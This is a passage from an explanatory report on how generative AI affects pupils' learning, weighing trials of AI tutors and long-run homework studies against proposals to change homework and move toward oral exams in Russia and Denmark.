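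In addition, 36% of the pupils offered a place and 50% of the others missed the final test. The estimated effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but leaving out the largest school cut the gain on the whole test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. They also calculated that six weeks had produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This figure depends as much on how little pupils normally learn in those schools as on the chatbot, and Russian schools should not expect a similar gain.

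A trial in Sierra Leone made a fairer comparison. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms in grades 7 and 8 to use AI or continue as usual. For eight weeks, the AI classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons. Among the 1,423 pupils in the analysis, those in the AI classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. The classrooms used the AI during existing lessons, so extra teaching time probably does not explain the gain, but Google was testing its own product.

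Google also took part in a British trial that compared AI with human tutors on Eedi, an online maths platform that schools use in ordinary lessons. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 took part in May and June 2025. When pupils got stuck, some chatted with a human tutor. For others, Google's LearnLM drafted each reply and a human tutor approved or edited it before the pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors approved 76% of the drafts with at most a tiny edit. Pupils who got the AI's replies then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

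This is a small difference in a small trial, and the researchers say that measuring longer-term learning will need a different approach. A trained adult also checked every message, which doesn't happen when a child uses a chatbot at home.

### Plain chatbots and disappointing results

A chatbot can help without special restrictions. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use GPT-4o through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

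Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3% on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. Some students broke the rules, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points over an average of 50%. That later gain is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

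The researchers also read the chats to see how students had used the AI. About 61% of the users had only asked for explanations or other help with their own work. A week later, these students still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test than those without AI. Another 9% had just had the AI do the writing. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better.

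That pattern is what Muzaev would predict, but it is the weakest part of the study. The students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in diligence from the start, and 9% of the users is only about six people.

Other trials found no clear learning benefit from AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, Bassner and colleagues gave beginners at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute programming exercise with ChatGPT, a tutor version or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither showed more learning on a supervised test. Franco and colleagues had 572 students in Nottingham study Esperanto for about half an hour and also found no reliable difference. In China, Dai and colleagues gave tenth-graders AI feedback on physics homework for five weeks. The effects on the final exam were small and could have been due to chance.

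Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested students without AI at the end, including the Turkish, Nigerian and Sierra Leonean ones, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The true average probably lies between 0.08 and 0.29. Most of these experiments took place at universities.

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) find a much larger average gain in maths, 0.52 standard deviations, in *LLAMA LIMA*, a review they update every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. Seventeen of those studies did not assign participants at random. The 12 that randomised individuals had an average gain of 0.35, which is a more reliable estimate.

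Pupils gained much more when AI was used alongside a teacher than when it replaced one. The estimated gain was 0.68 when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, and 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher, although only four studies tested replacement. Gains were also larger in primary than in secondary schools, and larger when a teacher led the work than when pupils worked alone. These results give some support to the September 2026 recommendations, which let the youngest Russian pupils use AI only with a teacher.

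The same review found no advantage for tools that researchers had modified to teach better. They produced a gain of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for unmodified tools. But these figures come from different studies with different pupils and lessons, and a plain chatbot may do well in a lesson that a teacher has planned carefully around it. The Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because it compared both kinds of tool under the same conditions.

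Claims of larger benefits warrant caution. A much-cited 2025 review by Wang and Fan reported large benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal's editors retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis.

Nearly all the trials with published results used models that are now old. The Turkish, Harvard and Nigerian experiments used GPT-4, and even the Middlebury students used a model from 2024. Newer models explain better and make fewer mistakes, but that may not change how much pupils learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the limiting factor is what students do with the answers.

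### Homework over months and years

Experiments last hours or weeks, and the pupils are usually supervised, whereas Muzaev was talking about children who will have AI throughout their schooling. The best evidence on long, unsupervised use comes from records of what pupils did outside experiments, and it is more worrying than the experimental evidence.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. They compared changes in results after pupils started using AI with changes over the same period among pupils who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18% and the work took 30% less time. But within six months, scores in the monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for senior secondary school and university fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

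The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that the loss was 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography but 9% in Chinese. Younger pupils lost more than older ones. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it scored just as well in exams.

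Those last pupils came closest to Muzaev's ideal in the Chinese data, and they showed no losses. But they may simply have been more conscientious. The whole study has this problem, because nobody assigned AI at random. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start using a chatbot for that reason, and her exam scores would have fallen anyway. Given the size and timing of the losses, this probably doesn't explain all of them, but the 20% figure may well be too high.

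There is similar evidence from America. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which pupils can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time secondary pupils spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The fall was 9% in middle school, and there was no detectable change among fifth-graders.

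Pupils who work faster may not be learning less, so the researchers also looked at college placement tests. When a supervisor was present, the time students spent on word problems did not fall, which suggests that they had not just become quicker at them. Their odds of answering one correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60 students in 100 would once have got a question right, about 53 would now. This estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, so it is far less precise than one might expect from a study of millions of interactions. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although the company has little to gain from reporting that students learn less on its platform.

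The long-run studies are consistent with the trials. The trials mostly tested AI in a lesson or laboratory, where someone else set the time and purpose. At home a pupil decides both, and she may use AI to finish sooner. Even if she learned slightly more per minute with AI, she could learn less overall if she studied for a third less time.

### Can pupils learn to choose the helper?

A school can try to design the software so that pupils use it well, or teach them to use any chatbot well. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool and some people, chosen at random, were steered towards using it as a helper.

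Two of the six used software. Pupils who used the Turkish tutor version scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than those who used the plain chatbot. The Munich tutor produced no better results than ordinary ChatGPT.

In the other four studies, researchers told people how to work with AI. Hou and colleagues gave engineering students a structured sequence of prompts, and these students scored 0.78 standard deviations higher than those who used the same AI without it. The experiment had only 95 students in total, so the true effect could be much smaller. Gallegos found a gain of 0.22 from written guidance. Kreijkes and colleagues studied reading comprehension among secondary pupils and found that requiring them to take notes while using AI added 0.13 to 0.14. But in Nottingham, Franco and colleagues gave students brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn, and the students pasted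 in fewer questions but did no better in the exam.

Instruction can therefore help pupils learn, but software does not always do so. The note-taking result may be the most useful for an ordinary school, because teachers can require notes right away without buying anything. None of these experiments tested whether pupils kept up the better habits at home months later.

Another weakness of software is that pupils can switch to something else. In the Turkish experiment, the laptops opened directly on the researchers' tool, and staff made sure that pupils used nothing else. A pupil at home who wants an answer but gets a hint can open another chatbot. The ministry's sovereign neural network would face the same problem if it withheld answers, however well designed it was.

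An AI tutor that withholds answers can also leave a struggling pupil stuck. A good human tutor gives a stronger hint and eventually shows the step. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), the researchers write that they know of no earlier study of whether guided AI tutors adapt when a student stays stuck.

Teaching pupils the difference between the two uses may not achieve much by itself, because many already know it. When Contractor and Reyes asked students at the end of the Middlebury experiment how AI affects learning, more than half said, without prompting, that it depends on how people use it. Yet 29% of the students with access to AI had asked it to draft text for them. American surveys of college students in science and technology suggest that 54% use AI to support their own reasoning and 46% use it as a shortcut to answers.

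Contractor and Reyes explain this through incentives. Before AI, even a student who cared only about marks had to learn something to get them. Now she can have a chatbot write the essay, and she is more likely to do so if she doesn't much value the knowledge itself. By this reasoning, Muzaev's advice will work best on pupils who already want to learn the subject, since a bored pupil can understand the advice and still ignore it.

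Experience with AI may persuade pupils more than advice about it. The Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their later test score by 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0. The real effect was 3.9. A teacher could have a class practise one topic with a chatbot and another without it, test both topics without AI, and let pupils compare their own marks.

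Courses in AI literacy, which teach what AI can do and where it fails, are harder to judge. The Nigerian programme, which began with a session on the chatbot's risks, including over-reliance, raised pupils' knowledge of AI by 0.31 standard deviations. The test measured only what pupils knew, such as that chatbots make things up, and not whether they did their own homework. Strohmaier and colleagues found that none of the 37 studies they reviewed had recorded how much pupils knew about AI beforehand, so they could not test whether better-informed pupils gain more from using it.

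The same doubt applies to the Russian ministry's new course on AI and information security. To find out whether it works, the ministry would need to look at what pupils do after the course and how well they perform alone, not just quiz them on the lessons.

### Are teachers ready?

Teachers would have to show pupils how to use AI as a helper, and many are still learning to use it themselves. About a third of teachers in the OECD's 2024 survey had used AI in their work over the previous year. Of those who had not, roughly three-quarters said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. Usage has probably risen since then, but writing a worksheet with a chatbot does not prepare a teacher to supervise thirty pupils using one.

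Teachers can also let AI replace their own work. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish maths experiment, ran another trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a Turkish chain of private schools. He and his colleagues titled their draft paper "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Sungu told FutureEd, an education think tank, that teachers may be using AI to generate homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results are not good enough. If he is right, teachers may need Muzaev's advice as much as pupils do.

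The Nigerian trial suggests that teachers do not need long training. Its teachers took a three-day course and received a handbook, a plan for each session and suggested prompts, so they did not have to invent a way of teaching with AI. Russia could do the same when it trains 250,000 teachers, by giving them tested lesson plans as well as explaining how language models work.

### Estonia's national programme

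Estonia is trying to teach good AI use nationwide. President Alar Karis announced the programme, called AI Leap, in February 2025. Its name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The organisers planned to start that September with 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, and add another 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers from 2026. OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT for schools.

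The plan combines access to AI with teacher training, which fits the evidence that AI works better alongside teachers. But its targets are based on how many people have accounts and training, and a programme could meet all of them without raising achievement, as happened with Peru's laptop programme.

Estonia's programme is also hard to evaluate because it started with two entire year groups at once, leaving no similar pupils without access to compare them with. Researchers could compare exam results with those from earlier years, but many pupils in those years already used chatbots on their own. Starting in randomly chosen schools a year before the rest would have given a much clearer answer.

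### What Russia has measured

The Russian surveys, such as those by HSE and Finuslugi, measure use and opinion, so they can't show whether pupils understood or remembered what AI explained to them.

The foreign results probably apply to Russia in broad terms. Russian ninth-graders, like Turkish and Chinese teenagers, study for high-stakes exams and have the same reasons to copy an answer. The size of the effects could be quite different, though, because it depends on how much homework schools set, how they mark it and how soon pupils face an exam.

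Muzaev is unusually well placed to find out, because his agency holds results from the EGE and the ninth-grade exam, which pupils take without AI. Researchers could match these results, with names removed, to surveys of how the same pupils used AI in earlier years. Such a study would resemble the Chinese one and have the same difficulty separating cause from effect. For a firmer answer, the Ministry of Education could choose at random which schools start its AI course first, then compare pupils' unaided work in the two groups of schools before the second group begins.

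## What homework and exams still show what a pupil can do?

Schoolwork still shows what a pupil can do if a teacher watched her do it or can question her about it afterwards. A text handed in from home shows much less, because a chatbot can now write nearly anything a school might assign. Muzaev has suggested changing homework and, more vaguely, exams.

### Muzaev's homework proposal

In June, Muzaev called for homework that AI "will not do" for the child. According to Vesti, he proposed learning by heart, projects and practical tasks, and said a task should interest or motivate the child enough to do it alone. RT's report listed studying the material instead of learning by heart.

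Life.ru paraphrased him as wanting homework that is impossible for AI, but his own words, "will not do", are less strict. They also cover tasks that AI could do but that pupils don't ask it to do. Schools can find few tasks that AI is unable to do. They are more likely to succeed with tasks where using AI would be easy to notice or would gain the pupil nothing.

**Learning by heart** passes even the strict test, because a pupil has to recite Pushkin in front of the teacher and a chatbot can't do that for her. It doesn't matter how she practised, even if a chatbot listened to her rehearse at home and prompted her when she forgot a line. But a recital mainly tests memory. A child can recite a poem perfectly without understanding it, and memorising would be a poor substitute for most essays and maths problems.

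**Practical tasks** still show only part of what a pupil can do. A pupil building a bird feeder has to cut the wood, even if AI draws the plan. But if the homework is to grow beans under two lamps and write up the results, a chatbot can invent a believable table of heights, and an image generator can produce photographs of the seedlings. Teachers have always had a similar problem with parents who build the feeder themselves.

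**Projects** are the weakest of the three if pupils hand them in as text or slides. AI can suggest a question, find sources, write a questionnaire, analyse the replies and make the presentation. It can also invent the replies. Personal topics don't prevent this, because AI can make up convincing memories of the 1990s for a project about a pupil's grandmother.

A teacher can make invented results easier to notice, for example by having all pupils measure the snow outside their own buildings on the same evening. The class can then compare the figures and ask about the odd ones. This would catch a pupil who made up a number carelessly, but probably not one who asked AI for a plausible depth. Asking pupils where they measured and what went wrong is a better check.

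Removing the reward for copying is often simpler. A teacher could set ten equations as ungraded homework, then begin the next lesson with a graded test of two similar ones on paper. A pupil who had a chatbot do the homework gains no marks from it and will probably struggle with the test. This also works for exercises that AI does perfectly.

Moving homework online does not help much. Chatbots can read a photographed worksheet, and AI agents that control a web browser can complete an online quiz.

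Muzaev's hope that pupils will want to do the work is reasonable but hard to rely on. A project on local football might interest five pupils in a class and bore the other twenty. Even an interested pupil may turn to a chatbot late at night with work due in three other subjects. Someone also has to design these tasks, and Muzaev did not say in these reports who would do that or who would give teachers the time.

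### Writing in class and keeping drafts

A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can write an essay can have them write one in class, on paper. Russia already does this nationally. Pupils in their last year write a supervised essay in December and must pass it to take the final exams.

The main drawback of having pupils write essays in class is that an essay that takes two lessons leaves two fewer for teaching. Denmark's government now encourages schools to move more written work into the classroom. The head of the country's upper secondary students' association warned that this must strengthen learning and not just move the work from home to school. A teacher can save class time by setting the reading as homework and having pupils do only the writing in class. Pupils could even use AI to prepare, as long as they then had to write without it.

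Danish schools have tried short supervised tests as part of new exams designed partly to prevent cheating with AI. *Evaluering af prøveforsøg* (Strandby, Kjer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three of these exams for the Danish education agency that designed them. In a basic maths course for adults, students sat a 90-minute paper test with only a calculator, followed by an oral exam on a practical case. Teachers at the 13 institutions thought this exam, especially the paper test, measured students' skills more precisely than the ordinary one. At vocational schools, teachers and examiners disagreed about a similar one-hour test, and several wanted it to be more relevant to the pupils' trades.

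Teachers can also check the draft history of homework. Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, so a teacher can see whether an essay was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once. A pupil can get round this by retyping a chatbot's answer. In 2024 Scott Crossley and colleagues tested a model that used the timing of keystrokes to tell original writing from such copying, and it was right 99% of the time.

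That result is impressive, but the people who copied had no reason to disguise their copying. Browser extensions can already type out a finished text at human speed, with pauses and corrections. Keystroke records also would not reveal that a pupil took her whole argument from a chatbot and wrote it up in her own words, and they add to the data a school must protect. Drafts are more useful for starting a conversation, because a teacher can ask why the pupil cut a paragraph from the second version.

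Danske Gymnasier (2025), the association of Danish upper secondary schools, proposed a similar combination for long assignments. Pupils would use AI openly while planning and writing. In the oral exam that follows, they would reflect on how they had used it.

### Asking pupils about their essays

In a short oral defence, a pupil hands in her work and answers questions about it. If Dasha, the seventh-grader with the essay on the Time of Troubles, argued that famine caused the crisis, her teacher might ask what evidence would change her mind or why an earlier famine didn't cause a similar crisis. A pupil who did the thinking can usually answer sensibly even if she is nervous, while one who copied the essay that morning will have trouble.

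She could also have AI write the essay and then spend two hours studying it, using the chatbot to practise answering a teacher's questions. She might pass the defence, but she would have learned a good deal about the Time of Troubles. The defence would not show that she can write, so a teacher who wants to check that also needs to see some writing in class.

The main objection to oral exams is the time they take. Examining 25 pupils for ten minutes each takes 250 minutes, or more than five and a half lessons, while the whole class can sit a written test in one 45-minute lesson. Marking narrows the gap, because at five minutes a paper the written test would take 170 minutes of the teacher's time in all, while she could mark an oral exam on the spot. But she can mark papers in the evening, whereas during oral exams she has to find something for the other 24 pupils to do.

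A teacher doesn't have to question every pupil about every essay. If she picks five pupils at random after each essay, the defences take 50 minutes. Each pupil has a one-in-five chance of being picked each time, and about an 89% chance of being picked at least once over ten essays. That may be enough to deter copying if the questions affect the mark and the teacher doesn't just pick the pupils she already suspects.

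### Which countries are moving to oral exams?

RIA Novosti did not name the countries that it reported were moving to oral exams, but Denmark is a good example.

Danish pupils who finished upper secondary school in 2026 were the first to have AI throughout their three years there. B.T.'s *Regeringen vil bremse AI-brug i gymnasiet med strakspakke* (2026) reports that 25 teachers had told the newspaper Berlingske that AI had markedly weakened pupils' skills. In sample checks, another newspaper, Politiken, had found a worrying drop in written exam grades. Neither is strong evidence that AI was the cause, but the education minister, Magnus Heunicke, decided not to wait for stronger evidence.

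On 6 August his ministry announced that pupils would have to defend written assignments orally. Orie's CNN report, *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments*, describes this as a rule for all exams written at home. B.T.'s *Gymnasieelevers skærme skal overvåges i kamp mod AI-snyd* (2026) limits it to the major written assignment in hf, a two-year programme. About 9,000 pupils a year write that assignment, according to Orie. B.T.'s account is probably closer to the immediate change, since the corresponding project in ordinary Danish upper secondary schools already ended with an oral exam.

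Universities have made the same move. At Aarhus University, the business administration programme has largely dropped purely written take-home assignments, according to Omnibus, the university's newspaper. Students usually have to defend those that remain, and the oral part counts for most of the mark. The chair of the programme's board of studies said it wanted to protect the integrity of its exams and diplomas.

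These Danish changes mostly replace unsupervised writing. The two maths trials added supervised tests on paper, so the changes don't support a general move away from tests. EVA (2025), a survey of marking practice in Danish upper secondary schools, finds that AI mainly undermines teachers' judgement of written assignments in which pupils can generate all or part of the answer.

One Danish trial dropped the supervised written exam in marketing at business-oriented upper secondary schools. Officials considered the exam at high risk of cheating with digital aids. Pupils instead wrote a project report during the course and then discussed it with their teacher and an outside examiner. But Denmark has allowed controlled internet use in exams since 2008, according to BGNES's *Artificial intelligence will soon be allowed in high school exams in Denmark*. Most EGE candidates write on paper, without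 internet access, so Russia has less reason to give up its written exams.

Countries also have older reasons for oral exams. France added a 20-minute one, the *Grand oral*, to its school-leaving exam in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it isn't evidence of how schools are responding to AI.

An oral exam can allow some use of AI. Under a ministry rule that applies from 2026, some Danish pupils may use it during the hour they get to prepare for their oral English exam, after drawing a topic. They must then present to the examiner without it. The head of the Danish upper secondary teachers' union wants AI banned during preparation too. A ban seems better for testing what pupils know about the topic, but the ministry's rule may be good enough for testing how well they speak English.

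### How well did the Danish trials work?

The marketing trial is the most relevant to Muzaev's argument because it combined a project with an oral exam and let pupils use AI. Pupils could work on the report in groups, but each received an individual mark based on both the report and the discussion. The examiners also considered how the pupils had worked, including any use of AI.

Seven in ten pupils said the exam had worked well for them. Some found the project hard, partly because of the group work and because they were unsure what the report had to contain. Teachers at the ten schools thought they could judge pupils' abilities better than in the ordinary exam. They reported no difficulty marking pupils who had used AI, and those interviewed said the format had removed some of the stress of suspecting people of cheating.

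On the Danish scale, which runs from −3 to 12, average marks were at least one point higher than in the ordinary exams at the same schools in 2023 and 2024. Marks also rose by about a point in both maths trials, though the vocational school result is based on only about 40 pupils. Strandby and colleagues could not tell why. Pupils may have been able to show more of what they knew, or the new exams may have been easier.

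The schools that took part in the marketing exam had not had higher marks than others in the ordinary exam in 2024, which rules out the simple explanation that stronger schools had volunteered. But the evaluation relied on opinions and average marks, and did not check whether a pupil who left the whole report to AI would have failed. The favourable opinions are a good reason to run a larger trial, preferably one in which the same pupils also sit an independent test.

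### Are oral exams fair?

An experiment in Scotland suggests that students may do better answering aloud than in writing. In 2012 Mark Huxham and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University reported that they had randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions in one of these two ways. Those who spoke got clearly higher marks. The researchers found no sign that any particular group was disadvantaged, although students tended to be more nervous about the oral exam.

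One reason for higher marks may be that an examiner can rephrase a question the student has misunderstood. This makes the exam more informative but less uniform, because one examiner may give a generous hint where another waits.

Short oral exams can be unreliable even with trained examiners. Val Wass and colleagues studied 896 British doctors who took an oral exam to become members of the general practitioners' college. Each doctor had two 20-minute sessions, each with a different pair of examiners. The scores had a reliability of 0.65, on a scale where 1 would mean that new questions and examiners left the doctors' ranking unchanged. The researchers estimated that five sessions with one examiner each, or four sessions with two examiners each, would raise the reliability to 0.78.

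That would take at least 100 minutes of examiners' time per candidate. School subjects may be easier to mark consistently than doctors' professional judgement, but a single ten-minute conversation is still a poor basis for deciding who gets a university place. It is much better suited to checking whether a pupil understands the essay she handed in, because a mistake there matters less and the teacher can ask again next week.

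Oral examiners also know whom they are marking. EGE markers receive written answers without names, but an oral examiner hears a candidate's voice and accent and can tell their sex. In 2015 Thomas Breda and Son Thierry Ly compared anonymous written marks with oral marks in the entrance exams of the École Normale Supérieure, an elite French college. Oral examiners favoured women in subjects dominated by men, such as maths, and men in subjects where women were more common. An exam board therefore has to measure bias, because it may not favour the group the board expects.

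Oral exams risk underrating the many pupils in Russia who grow up speaking a language other than Russian at home. Pupils who are shy or stammer may also know more than they manage to say. In the Danish maths trial for adults, students could use translation software in the oral part so that weak Danish did not hide their ability in maths. Extra time or a written alternative would similarly help some Russian pupils show what they know.

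Pupils can cheat in oral exams too. Someone with a micro-earpiece can repeat an answer aloud as easily as write it down, so Rosobrnadzor would still need its metal detectors. Follow-up questions make this kind of cheating harder, because pupils have to respond quickly and stay consistent.

### AI as the examiner

AI could make oral exams much cheaper by conducting them. In December 2025 Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos at New York University described a final exam in which a chatbot that talks and listens questioned 36 students over nine days. The exams lasted 25 minutes on average and cost about $15 in total, or 42 cents a student. At the same cost per minute, ten-minute exams for 25 pupils would cost around $4.

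Three AI models marked the transcripts separately, and their marks differed considerably. They then read one another's assessments and revised their marks. Of the students who answered a survey, 70% agreed that the exam tested what they really understood, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred the AI format. The agent tended to ask several questions at once, which is hard to follow by ear.

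The price is striking, but only 36 students took part, all from a university course about AI products. A school would first need to compare the AI's marks with those of good human examiners and test how well the agent works with a frightened thirteen-year-old who has a strong accent. A Russian school would also have to comply with personal data rules, because it would be recording children's voices.

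Muzaev seems unlikely to hand the EGE over to such a system. At his November meeting with parents, he said AI "does not cope" with marking extended answers and that nobody would ever replace the teacher in giving the final verdict, according to the Siberian news site Newslab. A computer marks the short answers, and an expert then verifies them. Still, schools could start using AI examiners fairly safely in practice conversations that don't count towards a mark.

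### What is changing in Russia's exams?

Russia's state exams already include some speaking. In the EGE in foreign languages, candidates talk into a headset for about 15 minutes, and experts mark the recordings. Ninth-graders have an interview in Russian with a teacher, in which they read aloud, retell a text and hold a short conversation. They must pass it to sit the OGE.

These two formats test different things. A recording is cheaper and lets a second marker check the first, but a computer that plays fixed questions can't ask a candidate to explain a suspicious answer. An examiner can, but giving 100,000 candidates 15 minutes each with one examiner takes 25,000 hours of examiners' time.

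In July, Muzaev said it was time to develop an oral part for the EGE in the humanities and phase it in towards 2030, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. His agency had already discussed the idea with the institute that writes the exam tasks, according to the newspaper's first report. He also said several regions would try out practical parts in physics and chemistry in 2027. These would not enter the exam for at least several years, because officials first need to find out which schools have suitable laboratories.

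AI was only one of the reasons. Universities had asked for the practical parts so that new students would arrive better prepared. Govorit Moskva reported that Elena Yampolskaya, an adviser to President Putin, supported an oral EGE in the humanities and said it mattered "not only" because of AI. She thinks anyone leaving school should be able to make an argument and answer follow-up questions. Grigory Nazarov, who advises teachers at a school near Moscow, told the station, without giving figures, that the ninth-grade interview in Russian had proved effective and that history would follow.

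In November, Muzaev predicted that AI would bring a shift towards oral and practical assessment. A week later, he ruled out new oral exams in any subject but history. The two statements are compatible if he expects the change to be slow, but the second makes his July target of 2030 look doubtful. He also told parents to expect no serious changes to the EGE or OGE in 2027.

Konstantin Mogilevsky, a deputy minister of science and higher education, said that universities had no plans to abolish written work in response to AI, Govorit Moskva reported. He argued that writing teaches people to formulate their thoughts and question themselves, though he also wants teachers and students to talk to each other more.

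The ninth-grade history exam is therefore the nearest real change. Rosobrnadzor has been testing three versions, which differ in how much the examiner does and whether pupils get the tasks on paper or computer, RIA Novosti reported. It plans to publish sample papers before September 2027. If it also had two examiners mark the same pupils independently and published how often they disagreed, schools would know how much to trust the marks before the exam starts to count in 2028.
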